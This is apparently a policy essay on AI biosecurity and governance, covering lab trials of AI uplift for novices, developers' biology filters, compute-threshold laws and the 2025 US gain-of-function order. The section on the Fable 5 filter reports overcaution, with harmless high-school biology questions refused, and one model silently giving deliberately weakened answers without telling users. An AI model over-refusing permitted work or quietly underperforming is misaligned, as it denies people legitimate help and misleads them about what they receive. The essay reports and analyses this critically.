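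The early warnings led to many proposals to restrict open weights, but the US government adopted none of them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. It also called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which is close to the narrowest measure the MIT team had proposed.

### Better models, and novices in a real laboratory

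By then the models had improved greatly. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers work out what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' average on the text-only questions as 21.1%, which is low partly because each question lists several statements and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones.

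The result fits Amodei's forecast that models would soon supply knowledge that had previously required a specialist. But this kind of test measures the model's answers, and an attacker would also need to understand the advice and carry it out. Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices with and without AI, one on computer tasks and the other in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* |
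|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and design problems on a computer | Laboratory tasks resembling the steps in making a virus |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |

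AI made a large difference in tests done on a computer. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as well as they could. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

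The laboratory trial is the most direct test so far of the claim in the MIT abstract. Hong and colleagues gave all participants safety training but no technical instruction, and the AI group used models without their safety filters. The participants worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second lowest of four levels. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

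AI did help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. The team later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold increase therefore looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a doubling is possible.

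The trial was too small to support firmer conclusions because so few people in either group finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also separate exercises with materials supplied, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

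Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The AI users lost some confidence in the models over the eight weeks, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them. If officials overestimate chatbots in the same way, they may be most alarmed by models they have not used.

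Experts expected a much larger effect. Before seeing the results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. The specialists and forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

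A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no clear difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes how employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria. With ten participants, the pilot could have detected only a huge effect.

The trial by Hong and colleagues took place two years after Amodei's testimony, at the early end of his forecast. Models could by then match specialists on difficult questions, but novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it. The MIT team's prediction that models would make such work possible for untrained people had not come true. It still might, since the models in the trial are now well over a year old and novices may learn to use newer ones better.

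Trained people may be a greater concern than novices because, although there are far fewer of them, they already have the practical skills that novices in the laboratory trial lacked. In a test that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on a planning exercise with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. No comparable trial has yet tested experts in the laboratory.

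### Developers tighten their safeguards

AI companies took precautions before the laboratory results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. Zhang and colleagues report that one factor was a trial in which the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold, but had not established that it had. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

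Both decisions fit Barnett and Thiergart's argument that safeguards have to go beyond what tests have shown, since a developer that waits for proof of danger may act too late. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR, adds that good filters take months to develop, and that companies that deploy them early can learn from complaints and block fewer harmless questions. Companies cannot run such a trial before every release. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running.

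This approach depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a later trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the filters for everyone, but nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded. This is the strongest reason to treat open-weight models differently, and it holds even if the early studies exaggerated what the models could do.

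### The Fable 5 biology filter

Anthropic took precaution much further in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that automated filters, called classifiers, checked each prompt before it reached the model. If a filter flagged a prompt, the system either refused it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company applied similar filters to cybersecurity.

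Anthropic's own filter was meant to prevent help with biological weapons, but it covered biology in general. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported refusals of innocuous prompts. In one informal test, Fable 5 refused 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, including all those on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was done at a single point in time and had few questions per subject, but it suggests that the filter blocked questions more for their topic than for their danger.

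The filter also hindered people who wanted to examine the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log rather than in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift and outperform experts on some highly complex tasks. Harmful requests are hard to recognise because legitimate work can look the same. For instance, researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A skilled attacker can exploit this by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

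Anthropic knew that the filter would frustrate biologists, but said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. This argument is reasonable for a short period, because programmers and lawyers got the new model sooner and most biologists could still use the older one. Fortune (2026) noted that users saw a notice when the system redirected a biology question, whereas Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers on another restricted topic without notifying them.

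On 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless questions, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. People could usually ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and coursework after the change, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

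The 85% figure gives a rough estimate of how over-inclusive the first filter was. For every 1,000 questions it diverted, the new filter would divert about 150. If the new filter still catches the dangerous questions, as Anthropic says it generally does, at least 850 of those 1,000 diversions were unnecessary. That share is close to the one in the hypothetical rule described earlier, in which 91 of the 100 restricted projects were harmless. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous questions either filter missed, or the assessments behind its claim of significant uplift, so outsiders cannot judge whether the first filter needed to be so broad.

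The filter at least changed quickly, while the US government took years to replace its gain-of-function pause and to divide its pathogen list into tiers. Anthropic could see every blocked question and had a commercial reason to stop annoying its customers. It also invited users to report wrong blocks, according to its help page. But users had no right of appeal and no say in the original decision, and a company under pressure from competitors could loosen a filter just as quickly.

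The August update helped professional biologists the least. Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to several of its models, including Mythos, with looser biology safeguards. The restriction now depends partly on who the user is, as it did under the 2021 export rule, but researchers without a well-known institution behind them may find it harder to qualify.

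## Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The MIT team's proposal for outside testing used a model's size as the trigger, but governments chose computing power. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that apply when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model.

Lawmakers worried about what models could do, such as helping to make weapons or breaking into computers. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, while developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of these rules, points out that a large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies plan it carefully. A regulator can therefore impose duties early, such as protecting the model from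 theft during training. Cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Because computation costs money, a high threshold leaves out most small companies and universities.

### The calculation

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

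operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Take two models that learn from the same 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion:

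- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
- 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The two most important legal thresholds are 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26. The smaller model is under both. The larger one is between them, so it would face extra duties in the European Union but none under the American rules. With this much data, a model reaches 10^25 at about 110 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion.

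Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used in AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The larger model would need 16,000 of these chips for about 12 weeks at that speed, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach it. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

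Training computation is only indirectly linked to danger. More computation usually reduces a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these steps is unreliable and call training computation "a very crude proxy for risk".

### What crossing each line triggers

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used computing power as a stand-in for danger. It covered "dual-use foundation models", defined partly by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons, according to an annotated copy by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models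 in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models that learned mainly from biological sequences, such as genomes, because of the same fear of engineered pathogens that lay behind the early chatbot studies.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Main duties above the line | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
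| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | In force, with penalties available since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, if training cost over $100 million | Test the model, be able to shut it down, pay for yearly outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
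| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its computing threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough that it could affect the whole European market. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and this duty can begin while they are still planning the training run.

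The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU postponed many of its other AI rules in 2026, including those on hiring and credit decisions, but National Law Review reports that it did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

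California's legislature first tried a stricter approach, passing SB 1047 in August 2024. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models* (Myrow, 2024) described the bill as an attempt to prevent AI catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

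SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but attached lighter duties to it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of this law. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), they must explain in it how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. California thus uses computing power to decide which companies the law covers, then requires the largest of them to set their own thresholds based on danger. The revenue test protects small firms, but a well-funded company with a powerful model and few sales also faces only the law's other, lighter duties.

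New York also moved away from using computing power to define large developers. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, used computing power and training cost together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then replaced this test with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

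Illinois has since passed a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override such laws for three years.

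### How a capable model can stay below the line

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, is the best-known criticism of these rules and calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies explained why its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, so policymakers could not have chosen it by testing a dangerous model above it.

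Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computation, through better data and training methods. Hooker notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion parameters. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the computation used in training depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as an 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion. But Heim and Koessler agree that the computation needed for a given ability falls over time.

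DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, is better evidence. It was one of the strongest reasoning models of its day. According to DeepSeek, its base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so only those 37 billion count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The further training that turned the base model into R1 would have had to use twice as much computation as the base model's training for the combined total to reach the EU threshold of 10^25.

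Developers then used R1 to improve smaller models through distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's answers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites DeepSeek's finding that a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across a set of benchmarks, while a counterpart that learned only by trial and error averaged 58.45. The French company Mistral found a much smaller gap, 60.71 to 58.91. Neither comparison measured dangerous abilities, but both suggest that a stronger model's answers can teach a small model skills it would have struggled to learn alone.

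The EU has partly closed this gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers must include the computation that went into the original model when they work out whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose. This is straightforward for a company that distils its own model, but one that copies a competitor's answers may not know how much computation the competitor used.

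Computation at run time is harder to deal with. A model can often solve a difficult problem by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use 1.4 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning about one problem, about one 45-millionth of its training total. Even a thousand times that amount would be a tiny fraction of the total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in a system that does more work at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also compared the EU, US and British thresholds and found that none of them takes run-time computation into account.

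Specialised models can fall even further below the threshold. Training a biological-sequence model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is just above the lower threshold Biden's order set for biological models, but about one-eightieth of the EU's, which applies only to general-purpose models anyway. Trump has revoked the order, and none of the other rules in the table has a lower threshold for biology.

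Proposals also differ on which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first and largest stage of training, since later fine-tuning typically added about 1%. They acknowledged that improvements after that stage could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. *Scale or Reason?* reports that leading laboratories increasingly rely on learning by trial and error, which comes after the first stage, so the part Heim and Koessler proposed to leave out has probably grown. The EU's broader definition, which includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, suits current training methods better.

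### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede many of these weaknesses but argue that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. In their view, tests of each model's abilities should then determine what safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's rules for online platforms, which require a platform with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks it creates. A large platform may be harmless, and the assessment helps regulators find out. They also argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties.

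In the hypothetical field described earlier, a ban on the whole category meant losing 91C, where C is the value of one harmless project. If each project in the category instead had to file a report that reduced its value by 1%, the harmless ones would lose only 0.91C in total. But the one hazardous project outside the category would escape the reporting duty just as it escaped the ban. A lighter duty addresses the complaint that thresholds burden harmless models, but dangerous models could still go unnoticed if they were distilled, relied on run-time computation or were specialised tools.

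The best answer to that problem is the prediction that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most computation. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that these have consistently been the leading models, so regulators who watch them should see a new danger before it spreads. Events since then mostly fit. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards in 2025 because of their newest and most capable systems. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, reports that AI models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Outsiders can't check the prediction properly, because the leading American companies do not publish how much computation they used to train their newest models.

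Even if the prediction is right, regulators may have little time to act. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released a reasoning model. If a dangerous ability spreads that quickly, models below the computing threshold will have it soon after regulators find it in the largest models.

The EU filter has begun to catch many more models. Hooker expected only a handful to be above 10^25 when the AI Act came into effect. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross the line within months. Cheaper chips are one reason. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million training run of 2024 would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026.

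France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. But falling costs are a reason to raise the threshold, while better methods are a reason to lower it. A single number cannot fix both problems, because raising it would free small companies from paperwork but also leave more models like R1 below it.

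The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold as a priority for the year. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, and a copy of the Act saved in September by artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25.

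Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentile of each year's models, and would combine computation with several measures of performance. This would keep the rule from gradually covering more ordinary models. But a company planning a training run could not be sure whether the rule would apply to it, since that would depend on what its competitors released. The company would lose the predictability that Kaplow sees as a main advantage of rules. In a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) instead propose regular reviews of the threshold, which would at least give companies notice of a change.

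### A line for reporting and a line for banning

The harm done by a crude compute threshold depends mostly on what the rules require for models above it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* calls Biden's threshold a "plausible first draft" because its basic purpose was to get a few companies to talk to the government about their safety plans. The essay is much more sceptical of using thresholds in rules that impose real costs on developers.

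SB 1047 and SB 53 show the difference, since both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to publish documents and report any critical incidents. Under SB 1047, the same developer would also have paid for yearly audits and kept the ability to shut the model down. SB 1047 would not have banned a model for crossing the threshold, and no other rule in the table does either. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal, but only in serious cases and not because of computation alone.

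Regulators could apply a ban at the EU's computing threshold without examining the model. The ban would outlaw the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example and leave DeepSeek-R1 legal, regardless of what either model could do.

Reporting rules are limited by what companies choose to disclose. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. Moses wants the law to make companies accept more outside evaluators. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step that is useful mainly for the evidence it produces for later laws, but only if governments can verify what companies tell them.

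California may soon add heavier duties. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification and emergency shutdown mechanisms, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed. If legislators apply these duties to models above the existing 10^26 threshold, mistakes about which models to cover will burden developers much more than they do now.

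## The 2025 US order on dangerous gain-of-function research

For years, US officials used a list of seven experimental outcomes to pick out pathogen research that needed closer review. In Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, President Trump used a very similar list to decide which research had to stop.

The order came one day before a new oversight policy was due to take effect. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had published the policy in May 2024. It combined oversight of two kinds of research that earlier policies had handled separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In January 2025 NIH announced how it would apply the policy to the two categories. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, meaning work with certain pathogens and toxins that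 someone could readily misuse. Universities and funding agencies would share responsibility for managing its risks. Category 2 was research that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, and it also needed department-level review, as under the 2017 framework.

Universities had been preparing for the new rules for months, and West and Bohn (2025) were still explaining them to research administrators that spring in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. NIH withdrew its instructions on 7 May, so the graded policy applied at NIH for about a day.

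The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, accuses the Biden administration of overseeing dangerous research too loosely and funding research in China, even after COVID-19 had revealed the risk. The order does not cite a new experiment. Trump was responding to years of complaints about oversight and to one outbreak, which people still disagree about whether to trace to a laboratory, but his rule covered every infectious agent.

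### What the definition covers

The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. It then sets two tests. A project must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
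4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has died out

It must also be a project that "could result in significant societal consequences".

Many ordinary experiments produce one of these outcomes. To learn how bacteria survive an antibiotic, a microbiologist may grow them in a low dose of it, keep the survivors and look for the genes that changed. The survivors are now resistant to a useful drug, which is the third outcome. Adapting a human virus to mice, as MERS researchers wanted to do in 2014, produces the fifth. The order has no list of pathogens, so the outcomes apply to a cold virus as well as to bird flu. It also covers research that unintentionally produces one of the outcomes, and scientists often can't predict an experiment's results.

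Only the order's test of societal consequences separates routine work from the kind of experiment that caused alarm in 2011, and the order does not explain what the test means. Officials would stop very few projects if they took it to mean a pandemic, but a great many if they took it to mean a local outbreak that closed some schools. The test also covers work that "could" have such consequences, which makes it broader still, since hardly anyone can prove that an accident with a live pathogen would be harmless.

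### From the order to the suspensions

On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). The agency asked the scientists it already funded to identify any such research in their projects and work out how to halt it safely. But OSTP had not yet issued guidance on what NIH should suspend.

In the meantime, some scientists had to decide for themselves whether to pause their work. Schor (2025) told NIH's own laboratories in a memo of 8 May, *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that safety officers were checking registered projects. Scientists who thought the order might cover their work could pause it before anyone made an official decision. They could let animal experiments finish as planned, but not infect any more animals.

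The agency went further on 18 June in a second *Implementation Update* (2025). It would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations. Scientists had until 30 June to find and report any project that NIH had missed.

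NIH also said it would not accept requests for exceptions, although the order allowed agency heads to make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP. During the 2014 pause, NIH had exempted ten of the 21 projects it had halted, so refusing all requests removed the main safeguard against an overly broad definition.

The penalties gave universities another reason to be cautious. Trump told agencies to write into future grants that, after a violation, both the scientist and the employer could lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. A university could therefore lose far more by failing to report a dangerous project than by reporting a harmless one, which might mean losing one grant for a time.

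### Which projects NIH suspended

By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them were for tuberculosis (TB) research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on TB, HIV and hepatitis C. The group also cited a letter to the White House in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

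The suspensions followed an argument inside NIH over who should apply the definition. The agency gave its side in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH leaders had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, for every project that could fall under the definition. The staff drew up a list, then "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects met the definition and removed the rest. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. Final decisions on each project would wait for the government's new policy.

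Treatment Action Group's less favourable account cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe. In both accounts, NIH suspended projects because they might fit the definition, even where its own specialists thought they did not. The June notice had called for suspending projects "meeting the definition".

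NIH can defend this as a precaution, since staff at an institute that funds a project have an interest in clearing it, and a short pause does little harm compared with a pandemic. But that argument depends on the pause being short and on the projects having some chance of causing a disaster. Scientists don't usually expect TB to cause a sudden epidemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics. Delaying TB research also does harm, because TB is the world's deadliest infectious disease, killing about 1.3 million people a year by Treatment Action Group's figures.

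NIH marked twelve of the TB awards under the third outcome, resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group, which has an obvious interest in TB funding, says most of the suspended TB studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, and that others aimed to weaken the bacterium. A lab-made strain resistant to the last effective drugs would be a real hazard, and a reviewer would be right to ask whether a study could produce one. NIH suspended these awards without first answering that question for each one.

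Some of the other choices are harder to explain. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report, says that NIH halted several projects that studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with pathogens.

### Did the definition reach most virology?

Critics said the definition could cover most research on infectious diseases. Treatment Action Group, citing the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), argued that it covered standard techniques many decades old. In late July 2025, ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, warning that the suspensions made it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests.

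NIH suspended far less than most virology. Even if it had suspended all 172 additional awards, the total would have been a little over 200, and the agency funds thousands of infectious-disease projects. These numbers leave out work that scientists paused voluntarily or never proposed, which nobody has counted. The critics would be close to right if the seven outcomes were the only test, because drug resistance, immune evasion and host range are central subjects in the study of microbes.

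Supporters of the order had a good argument against the old system. Under the 2017 framework, NIH chose which of its own grants to refer to the review committee, which reviewed only three in five years. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in 2016, before that framework, members of an internal NIH committee discussed whether a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through based on assumptions they had not checked. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has long criticized this research, but its account fits the other evidence that NIH's reviews were informal and rare.

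This is a strong case for giving the decision to someone outside the funding agency, but a weaker one for suspending projects under a definition with an unexplained threshold. In the meantime, the order also relied on self-policing, since NIH had given scientists twelve days to search their own work for violations. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, saw promising steps against misuse in the order but also a threat to research that protects people from disease.

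### The policy of July 2026

Trump gave OSTP 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the White House released it eight days later.

| | 2024 policy | 2025 order, as NIH applied it | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
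| Agents covered | Listed agents, and potential pandemic pathogens | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any biological agent |
| Level of harm | Depended on the category | "Significant societal consequences", undefined | "Significant negative societal consequences", defined |
| Who decides | University and funding agency, plus the department for Category 2 | NIH leaders | Funding agencies, with an independent board for uncertain cases |
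| Result | Review and safeguards | Suspension, no exceptions | Funding ban, or review if the case is uncertain |

The new policy keeps all seven outcomes and extends the sixth to animals and plants. It also counts creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) as making an agent more harmful. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims to achieve, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven outcomes, if the research could also have the required consequences. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after the independent board has confirmed that the ban does not cover it.

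The policy defines a consequence as significant if it does substantial damage to a critical system such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. This should help TB researchers, whose experiments are unlikely to cause such a surge. But trade losses also count, and the combined effects on tourism, hunting and fishing can too, so the threshold is still low for some animal and plant diseases.

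Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome only if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. This limit may not cover potential dangerous gain-of-function research, because the definition of that term uses a different phrase, "could potentially result in". Agencies will have to decide whether the limit applies.

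The policy addresses the complaint about self-policing better than the order did. *Science* reported that Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work. The government must publish the names of the board's members, and the board must issue a yearly report on its recommendations. The 2017 framework achieved neither. Scientists still judge their own proposals first, but they must do so in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered.

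Specialists had mixed responses. Marc Lipsitch, whose 2014 risk estimates had helped make the case for tighter controls, said it was very uncertain how the policy would work and that it could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Allen Segal of ASM found the instructions on weighing risks against benefits broad and possibly confusing. A footnote asks reviewers to weigh the value of new treatments, but the main text bans anything that fits the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

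The foreign provisions are much broader. The policy bars federal money for any life-science research in a country of concern, including studies of crop yields as well as experiments with bird flu. In the United States, universities that receive federal life-science money must report risky projects even when others fund them, but a private laboratory without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. The 2025 order called for a strategy within 180 days on risky research done without federal funding. The 2026 policy says that a working group will explore the options and that stopping such research completely would require new legislation.

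### Effects of the definition and of the delay

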